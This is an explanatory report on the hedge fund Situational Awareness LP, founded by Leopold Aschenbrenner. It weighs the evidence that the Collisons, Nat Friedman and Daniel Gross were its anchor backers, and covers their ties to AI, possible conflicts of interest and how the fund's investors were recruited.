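# The backers of Situational Awareness LP: Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross

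## Who first backed Situational Awareness LP, and how is it known?

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that invests on the expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, is close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024, when he was in his early twenties and had never invested professionally. He has said that its first large investors were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund grew very fast, then lost most of its value in July 2026 and sold its listed shares to the rival firm Citadel, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). By November Aschenbrenner was exploring ways to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's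 *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19, and did research on long-run economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2022 he worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed that November. OpenAI then hired him for its Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and dismissed him in April 2024. The official reason was leaking internal information, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice, and that he was really dismissed for a memo criticising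 the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

Two months later he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", the 165-page essay that gave the fund its name. For almost a decade, the computing power used for the largest AI training runs had grown about tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner extended this trend and added gains from better algorithms and from what he called "unhobbling", the removal of practical limits that keep a capable model working as a chatbot when it could work as an agent. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size would bring AGI by about 2027. AI systems doing AI research would bring superintelligence soon after. This growth would require chips, factories and power stations. He projected that training clusters would grow from roughly 10 megawatts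 for GPT-4 to 100 gigawatts in 2030, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He also expected the American state to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sets this forecast beside Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. The essay also claims that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, could see any of this coming. That claim is the important one for an investor because, if it was true, share prices did not yet reflect the changes he predicted.

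A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy or institutional investors. It may borrow, bet on falling prices and use derivatives. Its investors are typically limited partners, who put money in but do not run the fund. The "LP" in this fund's name stands for limited partnership, its legal form. An anchor investor makes a large early commitment that gets a fund started and encourages others to join. If the manager has no track record, that encouragement may matter as much as the money.

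Of the four anchor investors, Patrick Collison is Stripe's chief executive and John Collison is its president. Nat Friedman used to run GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and later went to Meta to work on AI products. Daniel Gross, Friedman's investing partner, co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence before he also joined Meta.

### The evidence for the four names

The best source is Aschenbrenner. He writes on the essay's website that he "recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, with anchor investments from" the two Collisons, Friedman and Gross, and he repeats the sentence word for word on his personal site, For Our Posterity. He doesn't give amounts or explain whether the four invested in the fund or bought a share of the firm that manages it. The second looks unlikely. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who pieced together the fund's history from official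 filings, found that Aschenbrenner and two colleagues are the only individuals listed as direct owners on the firm's March 2026 Form ADV, in which an investment adviser reports its owners.

Leopold Aschenbrenner announced the firm in June 2024, on the day he released the essay, in a conversation of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*). Patel names the four backers, once in his introduction and again near the end, when they discuss the new firm. Aschenbrenner doesn't correct him and goes on to explain why he is starting it. Patel introduces him as a friend and presumably got the names from him, so the recording is good evidence of what Aschenbrenner was telling people at the time, but not of much more.

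Early press coverage added nothing on this point. The technology news site The Information reported on the new firm in 2024, and jeffreycaruso (2024) copied a passage from the report to the forum LessWrong in *jeffreycaruso's Shortform*. In that passage, the reporter names the four backers "according to [the founder's] personal website".

The Wall Street Journal profiled the fund in August 2025, when it managed $1.5 billion. *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, a summary of that profile in the trade publication PYMNTS, calls the four the fund's "main investors". That is a bigger claim than Aschenbrenner's description of them as anchor investors, which means that they invested early. To be the main investors in August 2025, they would have to hold a large part of the $1.5 billion, and PYMNTS gives no figures showing that they did.

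Goldman's profile followed in October. She spoke to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner, as well as investors, and writes that the four "seeded" the fund. She repeated the line five months later in Goldman (2026), *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the 2025 profile, but a spokesperson for the fund answered some questions. The only named investor among her sources is Graham Duncan, a hedge-fund veteran who put in his own money and advises the fund.

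The Journal returned to the subject in August 2026, reporting who had money in the fund when it ran into trouble. 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong) summarised the report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *“AI股神爆仓”前*. The reporters cited people familiar with the matter for a group of Wall Street investors. The Collisons, Friedman and Gross come next in the list, which carries a caution that some investors may have used foundations, family offices or other entities.

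The Journal and Fortune are independent of Aschenbrenner, but it is hard to show that their evidence for these four names is too. The Information's evidence was plainly not independent of him. The August 2026 report comes closest to independent evidence, since its reporters had sources who knew the investor list, but Bao's summary does not directly link those sources to the four names. None of the four comments on the investment in any of this coverage.

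The names are still very probably right. Aschenbrenner publicly named four famous, easily reached people as his backers while he was raising money from others. If he had made it up, any of them would have had good reason to object, and he would have risked a fraud case.

### From legal entity to first sale

One possible start date for the fund is 6 May 2024, when its legal entity was registered in Delaware, according to the company record that kiankyars consulted. That was weeks after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and about a month before the essay came out. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected he had laid the groundwork while he still worked at OpenAI. The May registration is consistent with that suspicion, but also with him starting the fund quickly after his dismissal.

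Situational Awareness LP gives its founding date as September 2024 on its website. The main fund filed its first Form D, the notice that US rules require for a private sale of fund interests, on 23 September, when it had not yet sold any. A later amendment dates the first sale to 1 November. The period covered by the fund's first audit also starts that day, so 1 November is the best date for when the fund began operating.

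Patel had the four backers' names on the day the essay came out, nearly five months before the main fund took any money. So the essay's later fame cannot have won them over, though they may well have read drafts or heard the argument from Aschenbrenner in person.

In June 2024, it was also not obvious to everyone that they were backing a hedge fund. The Information described a firm "to back startups", and a LessWrong user who replied to the quoted passage took it for a venture capital firm. Aschenbrenner's websites used the phrase "investment firm", which could mean either. The end of the podcast was clearer. Patel titled that part "Launching an AGI hedge fund", and in it Aschenbrenner discussed Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, electricity companies and an eventual bet against bonds, all of which trade on public markets. The fund later bought private stakes as well, including one in the AI company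 Anthropic, so The Information's description was partly right.

### The $225 million figure

The amounts the four invested, individually or together, are not public. Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion*, a June 2026 article drawing on the Journal's reporting, reports that the fund started with "a few hundred million dollars". This is vague but probably the best figure available. Many accounts give the seed money as $225 million, a figure that seems to have begun as a typing error about something else.

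The earliest known use is from 5 March 2026, in Azuma (2026), *SBF's little brother turned 225 million into 5.5 billion in one year*, an article for the cryptocurrency news site Odaily. Azuma writes that the fund's disclosed holdings went from $225 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later, but later gives the first figure as $255 million. The total in the fund's filing was $254.8 million, kiankyars found, so 225 looks like a slip for 255. Azuma also states that the fund had not disclosed its initial size.

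Within six weeks, the $225 million figure was being used for the fund's starting capital. On 14 April a social-media account, Michael Burry Tracker (2026), posted a timeline of Aschenbrenner's life with the entry "Launches hedge fund with $225M". Syz Group's *The 25-year-old who bet on AI's infrastructure* describes the fund as "seeded with approximately $225mn in initial capital" and lists the four among the early backers. After the July collapse, Stanciuc credited roughly that sum to a group of investors that included all four. A day later, the Valyu newsletter's *Situationally Unaware* (2026) gives two versions. In its opening scene the Collisons alone provide the $225 million, but later the money comes from all four backers and Graham Duncan. The same issue reports that the disclosed holdings grew about twenty-two-fold during 2025 to $5.5 billion, which fits a starting value of $254.8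 million. Growth from $225 million would have been more than twenty-four-fold.

Insider Monkey's *From Fired Researcher to $13.7 Billion King* uses the $225 million figure in its original sense, as the value of the public holdings in late 2024, but says Aschenbrenner raised an initial $1 billion to $1.5 billion from investors including the four. This cannot be right either, because the main fund's filings show that it had sold a total of $997.9 million of interests to 65 investors by September 2025, ten months after its first sale. The $1.5 billion is probably the fund's size in mid-2025, wrongly dated a year earlier.

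Even the correct $254.8 million is a poor guide to what investors had paid in. The figure comes from a Form 13F, the quarterly list of holdings that large US investment managers must file, and covers shares in six companies at the end of 2024: $86.8 million in the chip designer Marvell, $59.1 million in the power producer Vistra, $51.7 million in Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, and smaller amounts in Talen Energy, Constellation Energy and Modine. A 13F leaves out cash, private stakes, many foreign shares and short sales (sales of borrowed shares, which pay off if the price falls), though it covers some options. But it includes shares bought with borrowed money. Investors could therefore have paid in well over $254.8 million or somewhat less.

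The Forms D do not show who the first backers were, because they give the amount sold and the number of investors but no investors' names, and the main fund filed its first one before it had sold anything. They do show that other people invested early. By mid-December 2024, a Cayman Islands fund that feeds the main one had sold $24.0 million of interests to two investors. A separate vehicle bearing the Situational Awareness name had raised $25.0 million from 32 investors, though kiankyars could not establish how it relates to the main fund.

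The only indirect clue to the size of any one backer's stake is the $5 million minimum investment listed in the first Form D. Four investors at that minimum would have put in $20 million in total. They could have invested less, since managers often waive minimums for people they want, but an anchor investor would normally put in much more.

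## What ties did the four backers have to AI and to the people who expected AGI soon?

Friedman and Gross were already investing in AI startups together when Aschenbrenner set up his fund. The Collisons' ties to AI came mostly through Stripe's customers, its former employees, and the research and publishing the brothers paid for. The four also knew one another and had funded some of the same projects. By 2026 three of them had positions at Meta, which expected to spend at least $135 billion that year, much of it on data centres and servers for AI.

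### The Collisons and Stripe

Stripe takes a fee on the payments it processes for other businesses, so it earns more when they sell more. OpenAI chose Stripe in 2023 to handle ChatGPT subscriptions, and in September 2025 the two companies introduced a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT. The Collisons wrote in their annual letter for 2024 that the leading AI companies on Stripe had taken about two years to reach $5 million in annual revenue, compared with about three for software-subscription companies.

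Meta is a customer too. Its personal agent, Muse, can shop for its users, and demand was so high that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get Stripe to raise credit limits, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn's (2026) *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. None of this business depends on AGI, since Stripe profits from a popular chatbot even if no smarter AI follows.

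The Collison brothers had known founders of two leading AI laboratories for years before Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI or the FTX Future Fund. Greg Brockman, Stripe's first chief technology officer, left in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor in Stripe. Daniela Amodei worked at Stripe for about five years before she joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

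They also paid for publications where people discussed these ideas. In 2025, Stripe Press, the company's book imprint, published *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI that Dwarkesh Patel compiled from his interviews with researchers. Goldman reports in her 2025 profile that Aschenbrenner wrote for *Works in Progress*, a magazine that Stripe funds, while he was a student at Columbia. The magazine only became part of Stripe in 2022, the year after he graduated, which weakens the link.

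Patrick Collison's most direct involvement in AI research is through the Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical research centre that he co-founded in 2021. In February 2025, Arc and the chipmaker Nvidia released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. To make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses, its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. Collison joined Meta's board in April 2025.

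John Collison has been closer to AI as an interviewer. In October 2026 Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came on his podcast to launch their new model (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Collison opened by suggesting that Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app yet. Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or more before he had seen the models it would pay for.

### Friedman and Gross

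Friedman was chief executive of GitHub from 2018 to 2021. In that time, GitHub worked with OpenAI to build Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology podcast, credits Friedman himself with building it. Copilot came out as a preview in June 2021, almost a year and a half before ChatGPT, so Friedman saw early that people would use a language model for real work.

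Gross came to AI through a search startup, which Apple bought in 2013. He worked on machine learning at Apple, then became a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator in 2017, where he ran its AI programme. In 2018 he started Pioneer to find talented young people around the world and give them money and advice. Stripe was one of Pioneer's first funders, so Gross had a connection to the Collisons six years before the hedge fund began.

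Friedman and Gross invested together under the name NFDG, after their initials. They also ran AI Grant, which began in 2017 by giving small grants to open AI projects and returned in 2022 as an accelerator that invests in startups. In 2023, when young companies struggled to rent AI chips, the pair bought 2,512 Nvidia H100 processors for a cluster called Andromeda, which they made available to startups they had backed. They were betting that computing power would be scarce, and Aschenbrenner's fund later made a similar bet in the stock market.

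All four put small sums into the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to use machine learning to read ancient scrolls carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius. Friedman helped launch it in 2023, a year before the fund existed, and Gross and the Collisons were among the donors.

Gross has the closest tie to Aschenbrenner's circle at OpenAI. In June 2024, about two weeks after the essay appeared, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy. Sutskever had co-led the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked, and Aschenbrenner had dedicated the essay to him. Gross was Safe Superintelligence's chief executive until he left for Meta in mid-2025.

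### What Friedman and Gross do at Meta

Zuckerberg announced in an internal memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained in June, that Friedman would join Meta to help Wang lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and head its work on AI products and applied research. After Meta reorganised the division in August, Friedman ran one of its four groups under Wang, according to Fortune (2025). Gross would lead the development of new AI features alongside Friedman, according to a New York Times report that Capital Brief summarised.

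Friedman still works on products, now as head of product for Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to a September 2026 TechCrunch story summarised in ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026). His main project has been Muse, which Meta launched that month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as an assistant that works on long tasks and runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud.

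The idea for Muse came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Early in 2026 Friedman suggested that a colleague, Mona Sarantakos, try it. She spent a weekend connecting it to her email and calendar, and by Monday it had turned her children's school notices into a briefing for the week. She told Friedman that Meta should build something similar, and became Muse's product lead. In a November interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), she describes Friedman as deeply involved throughout. By then people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

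Gross has moved from products to infrastructure. Goldman reported in March 2026 that he was co-leading Meta Compute, Meta's effort to build data centres and secure computing power. The other leader was Santosh Janardhan, Meta's longtime head of infrastructure. He is now handing over to Dave Brown, formerly of Amazon, and will stay on as an adviser, according to Quasim (2026) in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*. EconoTimes reported on 12 November, in *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026), that Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, leads Meta Compute, with Gross as technical leader and Brown in charge of infrastructure operations. "Co-leads" is therefore a little out of date, but Gross remains near the top of one of the largest construction programmes in AI. Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the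 third quarter.

### Investing beside the fund: MatX

The clearest case of the fund and its backers investing together is MatX, a startup that two former Google chip engineers founded to compete with Nvidia. Its first product, the MatX One, is a processor designed only for large language models, and the company expects it to handle more work than today's graphics chips. In February 2026 MatX announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street and Situational Awareness led the round, and the other investors included both Collisons and NFDG, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026).

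Bloomberg names the Collisons as investors in the round, but for Friedman and Gross it names only their firm, which may have used other people's money as well as theirs. The startup database StartupIntros lists all four as individual investors, along with Patel. Such a database can easily record a firm's partners as if they had invested personally, so Bloomberg's version is safer to rely on.

Another investor was Marvell, whose shares the fund already held in 2024. The overlap is consistent with a small group of investors seeing the same deals.

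SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026) reports that MatX had previously raised over $100 million from a group that included many of the same investors. Friedman and Gross were among its earliest backers, so the fund was helping to lead a round, at a valuation of several billion dollars, in a company that two of its own anchor investors already part-owned. A high price would have benefited Friedman and Gross's older stake at the expense of the fund's other investors. Such overlaps are common in venture capital, though, and Jane Street was putting its own money into the same deal, so the price is unlikely to have been set as a favour.

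### Were they "AGI optimists"?

Calling the four backers "AGI optimists" would conflate the belief that AGI will come soon with the belief that it will turn out well. Aschenbrenner holds the first much more firmly than the second, since he warns at length in his essay about losing control of AI systems and about China stealing them.

Investing in Aschenbrenner's fund is weak evidence of either belief. He told Patel that if markets priced in AGI immediately, an investor could perhaps make a hundred times their money. Even if the investor would lose everything without AGI, a hundredfold return would let the bet break even at a 1 per cent chance of AGI, and a tenfold return at a 10 per cent chance. A rich person could therefore sensibly put a small part of their fortune into the fund while thinking that Aschenbrenner was probably wrong.

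They could also have been backing him more than his forecast. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Friedman is known for "zeitgeist hacking", by which the researcher meant supporting people who can catch the mood of the moment and turn it into influence. This is one anonymous person's view of Friedman's motives, but it fits the investment at least as well as a firm belief in AGI by 2027 does.

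Gross has come closest to stating a view on AGI. In January 2024, five months before the essay, he published a list of questions titled "AGI Trades" on his website. He asked readers to suppose that AI keeps improving and that everyone can hire capable software agents. He then asked what would happen to the value of Nvidia, energy and copper, and which parts of the data-centre supply chain would be hardest to expand. Much of the fund's later strategy appears there in outline, but the list is a thought experiment and contains no forecast.

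The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence, which Gross signed that June, goes further, opening with "Superintelligence is within reach" and calling the building of a safe version the most important technical problem of the time. The founders promised to improve their systems as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to shield the work from commercial pressure. Signing it suggests that Gross expected very powerful AI fairly soon and thought it could be dangerous, though the statement gives no date. A year later he joined Meta, a large public company where commercial pressure is hard to avoid. The move may reflect how firmly he held to that part of the plan, or only what Meta offered him.

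Friedman's optimism has been mainly about products. When he and Gross relaunched AI Grant, they argued that researchers had raced ahead and entrepreneurs needed to catch up. If that was right, AI startups would be good investments even if the models stopped improving. Friedman's remarks about Muse also focus on products. He acknowledged that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it, according to ClawBeat, and said the aim was to bring that experience to billions of people. Friedman's boss, Wang, has told staff that he wants to reach superintelligence faster, but that statement shouldn't be attributed to Friedman.

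The Collisons became interested in AI through a concern about slow progress. In 2018 Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that science was producing less for each dollar spent on it. A year later he and the economist Tyler Cowen called for a new field to study how progress happens. By then Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, had already awarded a grant to Aschenbrenner, who was 17 when he won it. AI is attractive to people with that concern as a way to speed up research, and Evo 2 is an example. Arc took at least one specific risk seriously, because it left dangerous viruses out of Evo 2's training data. But that isn't evidence of when Patrick Collison expects AGI, or of whether he fears losing control of it. John Collison's interview with Zuckerberg is even weaker evidence of his own views on these questions, because he was a host asking friendly questions.

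All four could fairly be called optimists about AI. Their investments and jobs aren't enough evidence to call them "AGI optimists", and that label would also leave out the worry about safety that Gross put his name to.

### The dispute over incentives

Soon after the launch, some people concerned about AI risk objected that the fund would give Aschenbrenner and his investors a financial reason to want faster AI progress, even when slowing down would be safer. They thought the choice of backers made this worse, because people like Patrick Collison seemed to care more about growth than about danger.

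Aschenbrenner clearly has a financial incentive to want AI spending to rise. Almost all of his net worth is in the fund, its spokesperson told Goldman, and the fund mostly owns companies that gain when AI spending rises. He would have that incentive whoever the backers were, and it is harder to show that these four add to it. Limited partners don't choose a fund's investments, and Goldman reports no case of a backer steering Aschenbrenner. Any influence would have to be indirect, through their advice, his wish to keep them happy or the threat of withdrawing their money. Their jobs suggest that any advice would favor AI, since two of them build it at Meta and a third sits on Meta's board.

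The fund's investment in MatX could speed up AI more directly than its purchases of listed shares, because the MatX money went to the company to make AI chips. When the fund buys listed shares, the money goes to whoever sold them, and the company gains only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. One former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk, told Goldman that a fund of this size is "meaningfully providing capital". That is a fair description of the MatX investment but a stretch for the listed shares, given that the fund's disclosed holdings of $5.5 billion at the end of 2025 came to about 4 per cent of what Meta alone planned to spend the following year.

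A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people very worried about existential risk think Aschenbrenner "sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher told her that many agree with his arguments but dislike his stoking a race with China or raising money off excitement about AGI. A third person said that either he no longer thinks the existential risk is a big deal or he is "arguably being disingenuous". All three are anonymous and were talking about Aschenbrenner, not his backers.

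Some evidence counts against the charge. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he gave up OpenAI equity worth close to $1 million because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Someone who only wanted money would probably have signed. But he made that choice before he had a fund, and it doesn't show how he would act with billions at stake.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change", a plan for having an effect on the world. He argued that by betting his own money on his forecast, Aschenbrenner would earn a hearing in finance that an essayist could not. Douglas is Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, and Anthropic later took the fund's money, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the first step of the plan did work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and investors dumped AI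 shares. Graham Duncan, the fund's adviser, told Goldman that a major technology fund held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." Douglas's argument still lacks an example of Aschenbrenner using that standing to make AI safer, since persuading a fund to keep its AI shares doesn't do that.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about China. Aschenbrenner argues that a race with China is coming anyway and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. If he is right, a fund that wins him influence over American policy could do good even as it profits from the AI build-out. His critics think cooperation may still be possible and that announcing a race helps start one. On that view, the essay does the main harm, and the fund makes it harder for him to change his mind.

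### Does working at Meta create a conflict of interest?

Friedman and Gross joined Meta in mid-2025, and the Wall Street Journal still listed them among the fund's investors in August 2026. So for about a year, each apparently had money in a fund that bet on AI infrastructure while helping to run a company that buys a great deal of it. Patrick Collison was a Meta director for the same period. Executives and directors commonly own parts of funds, and doing so breaks no rule in itself.

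Of the four backers, Gross has the job that overlaps most with the fund's investments. According to Goldman, the fund was betting that limited electricity and computing capacity would hold AI back, and Meta Compute exists to secure both. She lists CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, among the positions the fund had opened or enlarged by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Meta had agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing power from CoreWeave. The deal shows how a decision in Gross's present job could move the price of something the fund owned, but it came before Meta Compute existed, so it isn't an example of him helping the fund.

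The other risk is insider trading. Someone who knows Meta's building plans before they are public has valuable information about its suppliers, and US law forbids trading on it or passing it to someone who will. Goldman mentions both men's Meta jobs alongside their backing of the fund, but reports no sign that they did either. Companies usually manage this risk by having employees declare their investments and stay out of decisions that affect them.

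MatX raises a similar question, since NFDG owns part of it and MatX, which makes AI chips, would naturally want Meta as a customer. Meta's own interests may be involved too, because it could be a small indirect owner of MatX. When Meta hired Friedman and Gross, news reports said it would take a stake in NFDG's funds.

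## How were the four backers and later investors recruited?

Aschenbrenner seems to have known at least two of the four before he started the fund. Patrick Collison met him in 2021, at a dinner that a connection set up "to discuss their shared interests". Friedman read one of his blog posts in 2023, and the two got in touch. Both accounts come from Goldman, who qualifies each with "reportedly" and doesn't identify the original sources, the person who arranged the dinner or the blog post.

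The shared interests in 2021 were probably in economics. Aschenbrenner graduated that year, and as a student he had written a paper with the economist Philip Trammell. Tyler Cowen could have made the introduction, but this is only a guess. He had written with Patrick Collison and had called Aschenbrenner, his Emergent Ventures grantee, an "economics prodigy". Aschenbrenner's essays for *Works in Progress*, which was not yet part of Stripe, are less likely to have led to the introduction.

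Goldman tells no such story about John Collison or Gross. The simplest explanation is that Collison came in through his brother and Gross through his investing partner, Friedman. The two pairs already knew each other well. In 2018, the Collisons and Friedman helped found a summit for about 200 scientists, economists, investors and entrepreneurs, according to Black in *Patrick Collison Dreams of an Abundance-Verse*. Gross may also have heard of Aschenbrenner from Ilya Sutskever, who had led Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI.

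Aschenbrenner was persuasive in person. Patel recalls a dinner at which someone with "a major voice in how things go" arrived finding Aschenbrenner's view of AI alien and left taking it seriously. Patel won't name the guest, who may have had nothing to do with the fund. Patel was also not a detached observer, since the FTX Future Fund, where Aschenbrenner worked, had given Patel a grant of about $20,000.

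### The pitch

Aschenbrenner's private conversations with the four backers aren't public. The closest available evidence is his public statements from June 2024, in the essay and at the end of Patel's podcast.

The essay's investment argument rests on a spending forecast. According to Valyu, the essay projects that annual investment in AI will rise from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Companies that sell chips, electricity and data centres would then grow enormously. Investors might naturally doubt that AI could ever earn enough to pay for this. Aschenbrenner answered on the podcast that if a third of Microsoft Office's about 300 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that alone would bring in more than $100 billion a year. Patel thought this was a lot to ask of a third of Office users. Aschenbrenner replied that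 the fee was worth only a few hours of an office worker's time each month.

He then explained which shares to buy and when. A company's growth would depend on how much of its revenue already came from AI. If AI sales double three times, to eight times their original size, a company that gets 2 per cent of its revenue from AI grows by 14 per cent, while one that gets 80 per cent from AI grows by 560 per cent. This, he said, was why Nvidia had been the only good AI bet of the previous year, even though TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. As AI became a larger part of other companies' business, he expected TSMC, memory makers and power companies to become good bets too, and eventually Google. Utilities were then excited about American power production growing by 5 per cent over five years, and he thought it would grow more.

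Patel asked why professional analysts had not already worked this out. Aschenbrenner said he used to believe that markets were efficient, but now thought that some groups of smart people, like those in San Francisco, could see the future before everyone else. His evidence was that a similar group saw the COVID pandemic coming, bet against the market and did very well. One success, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The argument was probably more convincing to people who considered themselves part of the group, as the four backers reasonably could.

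Besides earning returns, the firm was meant to be what Aschenbrenner called a "brain trust on AI". It would advise important people and speak publicly, which he said most experts could not do because they worked for the AI companies. Patel mentioned that a book had described Peter Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner noted that Clarium "blew up", but said he was going to try to build that kind of firm. He also told Patel that "not blowing up is task number one and two". As director of research, he hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked at Clarium.

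A venture capital fund would have been the more obvious choice for someone with Aschenbrenner's contacts. Another investor in Situational Awareness, who runs a leading hedge fund, asked him why he hadn't chosen one and told Goldman the answer. Aschenbrenner thought AGI would affect the whole world economy so much that he could take full advantage of it only in the most liquid markets, where investors can trade large amounts quickly. The argument has some merit, because a startup can take only so much money in one round and a venture investor can't easily bet against the companies that AI will hurt. But he still put a lot of money into Anthropic, which was private at the time.

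The pitch disclosed the main risk, which was that the firm would bet on AGI and superintelligence arriving before the end of the decade and would do badly if they didn't. Aschenbrenner repeated a friend's joke that he was perfectly hedged, since without AGI he would still be in his twenties and smart, though his investors did not have that hedge.

### From 65 investors to 135

The main fund's Form D filings show how the investor base grew.

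| Filing | Total sold since launch | Investors | Average per investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $998 million | 65 | $15 million |
| March 2026 | $1.76 billion | 93 | $19 million |
| September 2026 | $4.35 billion | 135 | $32 million |

These totals count money going in. They don't fall when an investor withdraws, and they leave out the fund's profits and losses, so they don't show the fund's size or how many investors remain. For example, the firm's Form ADV of March 2026 lists about 81 owners of the fund, 12 fewer than the Form D of the same month. Some investors may have left, or the two filings may have counted on different dates.

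The same Form ADV lists gross assets of $9.28 billion, more than five times what investors had paid in. Gross assets can include investments bought with borrowed money, but most of the fund's growth must have come from its returns. Hedgeweek's *AI-focused managers deliver fastest asset growth in hedge fund industry history* reaches the same conclusion.

The fund's returns probably attracted most of the new money too. About 60 per cent of all the money the main fund had raised came in between March and September 2026. The fund had gained roughly 270 per cent in the first five months of that year, according to Barchart. The filings don't show how much of the new money came before the July losses, but most of it probably did. On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fall in AI shares offered "some of the most attractive opportunities since early 2025" and invited them to add money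 by 1 August. Valyu, which describes the letter, writes that the money did not come. Within days of the forced sale, the fund was telling prospective investors that it was not accepting any money.

The separate vehicle that raised $25 million from 32 people in late 2024 may have let smaller investors into the main fund. They put in an average of about $780,000, far below the main fund's $5 million minimum. The vehicle's name includes "Nov 2024", the month of the main fund's first sale, and it was run through Sydecar, a company that administers pooled investments. If the vehicle invested in the main fund, it might appear there as a single investor, and the counts in the table would then understate how many people had invested.

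### Who joined, and who stayed out

Graham Duncan, the investor who also advises the fund, co-founded the investment firm East Rock Capital. In August 2026, the Journal named several more investors: Dan Sundheim, who founded the hedge fund D1 Capital Partners and is a major shareholder in SpaceX; Neil Mehta, who co-founded the venture capital firm Greenoaks; Feroz Dewan, who used to run Tiger Global's investments in listed shares; and the foundation of Gaurav Kapadia, who founded the investment firm XN. The later money therefore came from experienced professional investors as well as technology people who had liked the essay.

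The most surprising investor is Jane Street, the trading firm that led the MatX round with the fund, because it very rarely gives money to outside managers. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, much of it through the fund, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. Its stake must therefore have been worth billions at the peak. It is unclear when Jane Street invested, because Valyu calls it an original seed investor in one passage and a later arrival in another.

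Bao, summarising the Journal, credits much of this list to Aschenbrenner's personal network. Duncan, Dewan and Rob Granieri, a co-founder of Jane Street, all attended a private event of his in the summer of 2026. They had been in business with him for some time by then, so their attendance doesn't show whether they were his friends before they invested.

Pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds usually provide most of the money in a hedge fund this large. Many of them stayed out because Aschenbrenner had no investment record. Aksia, a consultancy that evaluates funds for such clients, met him in March 2025, about four months after the fund began operating. In its report, which the Journal obtained, Aksia praised his intellect and connections but warned that overconfidence might lead to problems with risk management, especially if the fund really was borrowing heavily.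 Sixteen months later, the fund nearly collapsed, much as Aksia had warned.

One of Aschenbrenner's former OpenAI colleagues, now a founder, had a similar worry and told Goldman that they would want "really strong governance" before giving money to such a young manager.

In October 2025 a spokesperson for the fund gave Goldman a more conventional description of its investors, saying they were global and included West Coast founders, family offices, institutions and endowments. The Journal reported that most of the money came from wealthy individuals, which is more informative and doesn't contradict the spokesperson, who gave no proportions. Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil* also describes substantial backing from rich people and family offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the press reports names an endowment. "Global" is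 accurate but generous, since the March 2026 Form ADV puts the share owned by people outside the United States at about 14 per cent.

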